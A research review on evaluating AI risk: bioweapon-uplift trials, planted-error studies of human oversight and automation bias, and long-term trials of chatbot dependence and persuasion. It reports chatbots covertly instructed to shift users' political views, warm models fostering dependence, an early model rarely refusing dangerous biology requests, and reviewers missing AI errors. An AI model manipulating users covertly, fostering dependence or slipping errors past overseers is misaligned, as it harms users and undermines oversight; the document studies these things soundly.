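The gains were probably so much larger than in the laboratory because the computer tasks required what the models are good at. On most of the sets, the best model did better alone than novices did with AI, so a novice could often have done well by copying the model's answer. Someone in a laboratory also has to act on the answer. Newer AI cannot explain the difference, because both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

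The questions also gave the relevant facts, already selected and put in technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when a reply is wrong. Even at the computer, participants with AI who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time.

AI didn't help on one problem set. Participants scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper provided much of the help AI would otherwise have given. If so, much of AI's advantage came from finding information, which matters less when a task is difficult for other reasons.

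Romero-Severson and colleagues ran the third study, a pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work spent three days trying to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. A final test found the intended product in three cases with the model and two without.

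With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead of that size or more about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which made the task easier for everyone and made any benefit from AI harder to detect. The pilot's results are consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

The researchers learned more from watching the participants than from the scores. In an early version of the study, a model with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. The later analysis of Active Site's transcripts supports their view that description is valuable. But description can't show whether AI doubles the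 number of people who succeed, which is what a developer most needs to know when deciding on safeguards.

### What the experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast for completing the three core tasks was 27% with AI and 12% without it. Most respondents overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

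The 17 virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 40% and 30%. The 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, made the most accurate, with medians of 16% and 8%, and the 30 biosecurity experts were in between. These groups are small, so the ranking could be partly luck. The virologists may also have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

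Before and after learning the result, the forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged. A small change seems reasonable, since the trial covered only part of one route to an outbreak and used models that newer ones were already replacing.

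The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often the failures had involved bad advice. After overestimating the 2025 models, they may have overcorrected and set these forecasts too low.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

A trained biologist who wants to do harm is much closer to succeeding than a student with no lab experience. If AI supplies the one piece of expertise the biologist lacks, a trial with students won't detect that risk.

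The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber specialists, and a central fear about AI is that it will let them do what only specialists can do now. The effect is also easier to see in people who would otherwise fail. The right population depends on the danger, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two. The first is a model that gives significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. The second is a model that can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Active Site's participants are reasonable stand-ins for people with basic technical training, but their results provide little evidence about the second danger.

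METR therefore wants researchers to start developing trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is original research, and the work needs stricter oversight.

Developers have already run studies with experts, though these assessed plans and written protocols. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of the model's system card, participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. None produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

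In September 2026, Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Such a wide spread may be due as much to differences between the raters and their questions as to the model itself.

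Anthropic also used a defensive task as a proxy. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams those were, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is a good way to study expert-level help without asking anyone to design a weapon. However, every team used the model, so the only evidence of what they would have managed without it is that seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible.

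Outside testers and developers have nonetheless concluded that recent models can help skilled people. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. SecureBio concluded in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that an OpenAI model can meaningfully help experts, though human judgement is still necessary. Neither conclusion comes from a randomised trial in a laboratory, so nobody knows how much of this help would carry over to work with real equipment.

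### Long trials and short release schedules

SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. An eight-week trial begun on 26 October would have ended on 21 December, more than a month after the release.

Short tests can still find problems in time to fix them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its outer filters disabled rarely refused requests in one test of dangerous biology. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Because this test covered only the model and its safeguards, it couldn't show what a novice would achieve with the model's help.

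Preparing a trial takes much longer than running it. METR reports that the Active Site study cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. Leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount, with METR putting one at $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. People who can run such a trial well are harder to find than the money. Once the team has recruited participants, adding another model costs relatively little.

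METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, while developers keep using benchmarks for every release. Each trial would show how well benchmark scores match what people can do in practice. But that match could change between trials as models improve and people get better at using them. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing benchmarks on the trials. Researchers would find the points where AI makes a difference to real people, then turn those points into tests for later models. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether 2026 models repeated the mistakes of the 2025 ones. This approach is quick and puts no one at risk, but it can't show what a novice would do with a later model's better advice.

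Another option is to simulate the laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model does simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Developers could repeat such a test for every release. It measures how much the model can do by itself, which may become the more important question as laboratories automate.

Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Building safeguards early is sensible, but it gives companies less reason to run trials, and without trials no one can tell whether the benchmarks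 still track what people can do.

Testing at intervals also relies on the company being able to correct its mistakes. Suppose a trial in March shows that a model released in January is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards within days. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), people will already have copies that it cannot recall.

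## What do planted errors show about human oversight?

Novices in the Active Site trial sometimes followed wrong advice from AI models, but researchers learned this only later, from transcripts and notebooks, and couldn't control when the models would be wrong. When researchers plant errors, they choose where the errors appear and know the right answer in every case. If the health company has nurses check answers before patients see them, and plants wrong doses to test the nurses, it should also count how many correct answers the nurses reject, because a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error.

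Companies often rely on a human check as their last safeguard, and the law sometimes requires one. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Even people with that power may not use it, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

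### From hidden operators to adjustable AI

The planted-error method grew out of "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the machine while participants believe it is working by itself. Designers can use these studies to test a system before building it, and the hidden person can make mistakes on cue.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues planted errors in a robot's navigation. A hidden researcher steered the robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", as it led volunteers to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in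 by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, though half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes before.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake, since the back exit could have been the safer one. Volunteers may also have assumed that no university would put them in real danger. Smaller follow-up tests give better evidence of excessive trust, because some people still obeyed when the robot sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

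*HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022), a testing tool from Microsoft Research, replaces the hidden person with software whose quality the tester sets in advance. Crowd workers used a prototype email program for six sessions, the first two without AI. In some of the eight tests, the AI flagged emails that mentioned an event. At its better setting, it found 80% of these emails and 80% of its flags were right. At its worse setting, both figures were 50%. The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed data from 313.

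People used the event feature less when it got worse halfway through, but didn't change how much they used it when it got better. "It was wrong so often I just ignored it," one of them explained. People using an AI search feature responded to changes in both directions, perhaps because anyone can see whether a search has found the right email.

The robot's early mistakes had no visible effect on trust in the main experiment, but the email event feature's early mistakes did lasting damage. The email users had plenty of time and could read the messages themselves, while people in a smoky corridor had no such alternative. The result of a planted-error test therefore depends on what people can do instead of trusting the machine, as well as on the order in which they encounter its failures.

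### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

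Three doctors who didn't know which group each answer came from scored its diagnosis, reasoning and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

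These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those.

The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial can't show how much of it the wrong advice caused, because no group worked without AI. The control arm got correct recommendations, so doctors who got wrong ones would have scored lower even if they had ignored them. For example, if doctors scored 75% on these cases without AI, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice, 10 points of the 28-point gap would come from not getting correct advice and only 18 from the error.

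Losing the AI's help is a less plausible explanation for the results of an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Its 27 radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Even inexperienced radiologists would presumably get more than 20% right without any suggestions, so many must have been following the wrong ones.

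*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help. The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

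The result is encouraging, but the trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it is. When researchers put a mistake into one model's advice, other models have a good chance of spotting it. But several models can share a real mistake, and the light might then be green when a doctor needs a warning. The company could check this by planting mistakes that its chatbot has actually made.

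### Programmers who checked the wrong things

People can also miss errors even when they check quite hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a visible failure, which failed an automatic check and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the check. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

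Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

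| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss comes between the first two rows, because in 23 tasks people only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In five, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant. The health company could easily make the same mistake by counting how many answers its nurses open or how many times they click "reviewed".

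The time people spent on a task was a better indication of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Programming skill also helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

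Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure made people more careful for a short time, and that one success was enough to undo this.

However, the 11 tasks came from six people, and the results don't fit the explanation very well. Participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the extra care had just worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. These six people may have been unlucky or less skilled, which seems more likely than a single success making people much more careless than they were to begin with. A larger study that deliberately varied the gap could settle the question.

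### When people see more errors

The experiments so far compare faulty output with sound output, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the AI failed. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price only if they had bid at least as much, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

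Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Actual bids therefore fell by $0.06 rather than $0.20, which means that participants on average responded only weakly to a large difference in reliability. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI.

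Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones. The bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company therefore can't count on users to become suspicious when its product fails at something easy. But the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and people who are willing to use a tool may still check its work.

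In the field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations of varying quality. Harvard D3 reports that recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to choose its preferred candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions overall, because people stop contributing their own judgement.

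Making the AI less reliable on purpose would be a strange way to help people catch its errors. In research on older kinds of automation, summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

### Do frequent errors keep people too alert?

If people pay more attention to machines that fail often, planted-error studies may overestimate how well people catch mistakes in real use. The doctors in the two trials faced errors in half their cases, and four of the six tasks in the coding study contained a fault. An AI system good enough to release may make a serious mistake in one answer out of 50 or 500, and a person who has just approved 300 good answers is not in the same state of mind as a volunteer in an experiment.

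People miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory search task in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are less willing to call a doubtful item a target.

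Experts at their normal work show a similar pattern. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload, so cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases had been added. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

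The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But motivation, the obvious alternative explanation, should have helped the radiologists find more cancers in the clinic, where they believed they were looking at real patients. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. None of this research involved checking an AI system's work, but people reading a chatbot's answers would probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, and they are also tempted to trust the chatbot.

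More reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking the majority view of seven students made the miss rate higher still. If each of three independent reviewers has a probability *p* of catching an error, the probability that a majority catches it is

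*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At the 39% detection rate from the coding study, a majority of three would catch only 34%. If a single objection were enough to stop the answer, the three would catch 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%. They would also stop more good answers, and real reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, so the true gain would be smaller.

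Epping and colleagues also found a partial remedy. On a platform where people label medical images, they mixed in images with known answers and told the labellers after each one whether they had been right. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were, although the share of cancerous cells in the other images was 20% in both cases. The company could use planted errors in the same way to keep its nurses alert after release. But a test that makes people more alert can't also measure how alert they would have been without it. The coding study may have made its participants more alert too. One came to suspect "a trap in the questions", and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results halfway through.

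To measure ordinary alertness, the company would have to plant errors rarely and in normal work, as the mammogram study did. Planting 50 errors at a rate of 1% would require about 5,000 answers. Nurses who together check 250 answers a day would finish in 20 working days, which is feasible in a pilot before full release. Someone would have to make sure that no planted dose reached a patient. The estimate would still be rough. If the nurses missed 15 of the 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 19% to 44%.

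Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted cases for routine quality checks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) likewise notes that tests can reveal when a human check has stopped working without anyone realising. Routine checks would suit the health company, whose nurses may do excellent work in the first week but become bored by the third month.

### From a miss rate to faulty work

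A planted-error study measures how often people miss errors, and the company wants to know how many errors will get past them. To find out, it has to multiply the miss rate by the rate at which the AI really makes errors:

share of tasks that go out faulty = share with a silent defect × share of defects missed

In the coding study, people failed to fix 61% of silent defects. If the same rate held for a coding agent that left a silent defect in 2% of its tasks, 200 of every 10,000 tasks would have a defect, and reviewers would let through about 122 of them, or about 1.2% of all tasks.

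The miss rate might not carry over to real use, since it varied widely even within the study. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The share of tasks that go out faulty would be 0.5% if all defects were of the easiest kind and about 1.8% if all were of the hardest. People might miss more defects when defects are rare, as happened with the mammograms. They might miss fewer when they have real responsibility, since one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

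The result can't exceed 2% whatever the miss rate, because reviewers can only miss defects that exist. The assumed 2% therefore matters at least as much as the 61%. The company has to estimate it separately, for example by having specialists examine a random sample of the AI's unaltered work.

In the laboratory search task, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer, but the number of missed targets per 1,000 trials fell from 35 to 3 because there were far fewer targets to miss. If people reviewing AI behave similarly, fewer errors will get past them when the system is more reliable, even though they will catch a smaller share of its errors.

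False alarms also matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose reviewers catch 39% of the 200 defects and wrongly reject 5% of the 9,800 good tasks. They would stop 78 defective tasks and 490 good ones, or about six false alarms for every real catch. A manager might well tell them to be less strict, and the miss rate would rise again.

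## How are slow harms to mood, belief and dependence tested?

A nurse who checks a health chatbot's answers can catch a wrong dose, but she can't see that a lonely patient is coming to depend on the chatbot, because no single answer contains anything wrong.

Single-session tests have the same weakness. Suppose a week of chatting adds *d* points to a user's score on a dependence questionnaire, and a share *r* of any earlier increase remains a week later. After *n* weeks, the total increase is

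*d* × (1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *r*)

If *d* is 1 point and half of the increase remains each week, the total levels off at 2 points. If nine-tenths remains, the total is 5.7 points after eight weeks and approaches 10. The increase after one week is 1 point in both cases, so the company can't tell from a one-week test which to expect. The weekly effect may also change as users get bored or start to confide more.

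A longitudinal trial measures the same people repeatedly, which shows whether an effect grows, levels off or fades. Measuring people before the trial starts also makes it more precise. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score reduces the unexplained variance to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original value, so the trial needs only about a third as many people. But frequent questions can affect the answers, since someone asked every week whether they miss the chatbot may start to think about missing it.

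### A friendly chatbot over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied short and long exposure to versions of the Llama 3.1 model that were more or less inclined to form a relationship with the user. They made these versions by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers, to the model's internal calculations in larger or smaller amounts. In one trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

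In the first session of the long trial, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions became sadder each week when the conversations ended, and after four weeks they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session trial, that difference was 1.3 points a month later, which could easily be chance. A company that tested its chatbot for one session would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of a warm personality and missed most of the attachment.

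In this trial, the researchers randomly assigned how warm the model was. Attachment was highest at a moderate level of warmth, while the warmest version put some people off. A trial that compared only the least and most warm versions would have underestimated the effect. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

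Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated that using a warm version instead of a cold one led to this pattern in one extra person out of every 23, or about 4 percentage points more. The estimate was one in 11 for people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

The pattern is not enough for a diagnosis, because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can miss a harmless daily habit. Random variation in the ratings would also put some people in this group, so the difference between the versions is better evidence than the 23%.

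Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' mental health or social lives. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people in the single-session trial, so the difference may have arisen because discussing politics helped a little, not because discussing emotions hurt. That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

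Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants noticed it. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people, found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Every week, participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

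People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which doesn't account for changes during the month.

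The trial's randomised comparisons are separate from this correlation:

| Comparison | Evidence | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Random assignment | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Random assignment | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Random assignment | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | Correlation | +0.03 | +0.10 |

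All of these differences are small. Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

The randomised comparisons also have a weakness, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent talking. People using the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and those using text for 4.4 minutes. If the voice made people talk longer, and talking longer made them lonelier, the adjustment would hide that harm.

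Adjusting for usage time may also mean comparing different kinds of people. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but long for text, so the text users who reached it may have been needier to begin with, which would make the voice look better than it is. A company deciding whether to release a voice mode needs the unadjusted difference between the arms, which includes the effect of any extra use.

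Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it, and the time of year could also have affected people's social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with a non-AI comparison, in which 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

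Studies of existing users can cover longer and heavier use, but like the usage correlation, they cannot rule out other causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. Surveying people twice helps show which change came first, but a third factor, such as losing a job, could still have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being.

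### Dropout and stopping rules

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial completed it. The researchers also excluded people who missed three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. The results therefore cover people willing to keep up a daily routine, and may leave out those who found the chatbot upsetting.

Suppose the health chatbot makes 100 out of 1,000 users miserable. If half of those 100 leave the trial, along with a tenth of the other 900, only 50 of the 860 people who answer the final questionnaire will be miserable, or 5.8% instead of 10%. Equal dropout in both arms wouldn't rule out this bias, since people might leave one arm because they were miserable and the other because they were bored. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of participants in their long trial, with no detectable difference in retention between arms. The company should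 let patients stop using the chatbot but ask them to keep answering the questionnaires.

Thresholds for withdrawing a participant or stopping the trial work only if researchers notice the harm in time. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, but participants pressed it only for technical problems. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none. Measures like these can detect one person in trouble but not a slight worsening across hundreds of people.

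To detect that, someone has to compare the arms while the trial is still running. If the company tests for harm four times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. Using a threshold of about 1.8% for each test brings that chance back to 5%. A company might reasonably accept a higher chance of false alarms, because hurting people by continuing a harmful trial is worse than wasting money by stopping a safe one.

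### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Some persuasion studies have found large changes in opinion after a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They talked either to an AI model or to one of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

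The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

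Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

An immediate measurement therefore overstates the lasting effect of one conversation, but a chatbot could make its case repeatedly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated persuasion with 3,160 American voters. The participants first used a chatbot as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. The researchers then gave some of them a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.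 Others kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

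The covert chatbot often had no chance to present its argument. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those who heard it because of their assignment. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap.

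Another reason is that the covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The timing also favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have heard their last argument weeks before. They also cancelled a planned second follow-up because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point change lasted. If the change faded as much as the AI's effect did in the British experiments, it would shrink to about 3 points within a year.

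Covert persuasion showed no clear sign of building up. Weekly surveys showed no steady increase. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but they weren't more persuaded. But even the group with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment can't show what effect dozens would have.

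The researchers chose a subject they expected people to be easily persuaded on and paid participants to use the chatbot often, which probably increased the effect. But they also warned participants that they might encounter persuasion, and they limited the chatbot to a brief mention in each conversation. A company whose chatbot argued harder might change more minds, but it might also lose users. People in the covert group already found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

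To predict the effect of long exposure, a company needs to know how often users will encounter the behaviour, what each encounter does and how long the effect lasts. A short test can measure only what one encounter does, and no general rule converts that result into a long-term one. In the persuasion experiments, short tests made the danger look larger than it was in everyday use, while in Kirk and colleagues' trials, a single session missed most of the attachment.

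### People in crisis

The trials so far have recruited mostly ordinary adults. The greatest concern is for people who are suicidal, psychotic or manic, but it would be unethical to randomly assign them to a chatbot that might reinforce their symptoms.

The health company could run a supervised clinical trial of a version that had passed earlier tests. Patients would keep their usual care, and clinicians would read the conversations as they came in and phone anyone who seemed to be in danger. The trial can show whether patients do better with the chatbot under supervision, but not what would have happened without the clinicians, who step in just when a conversation becomes dangerous. The company should therefore report how often they stepped in, since there may be no one watching after release.

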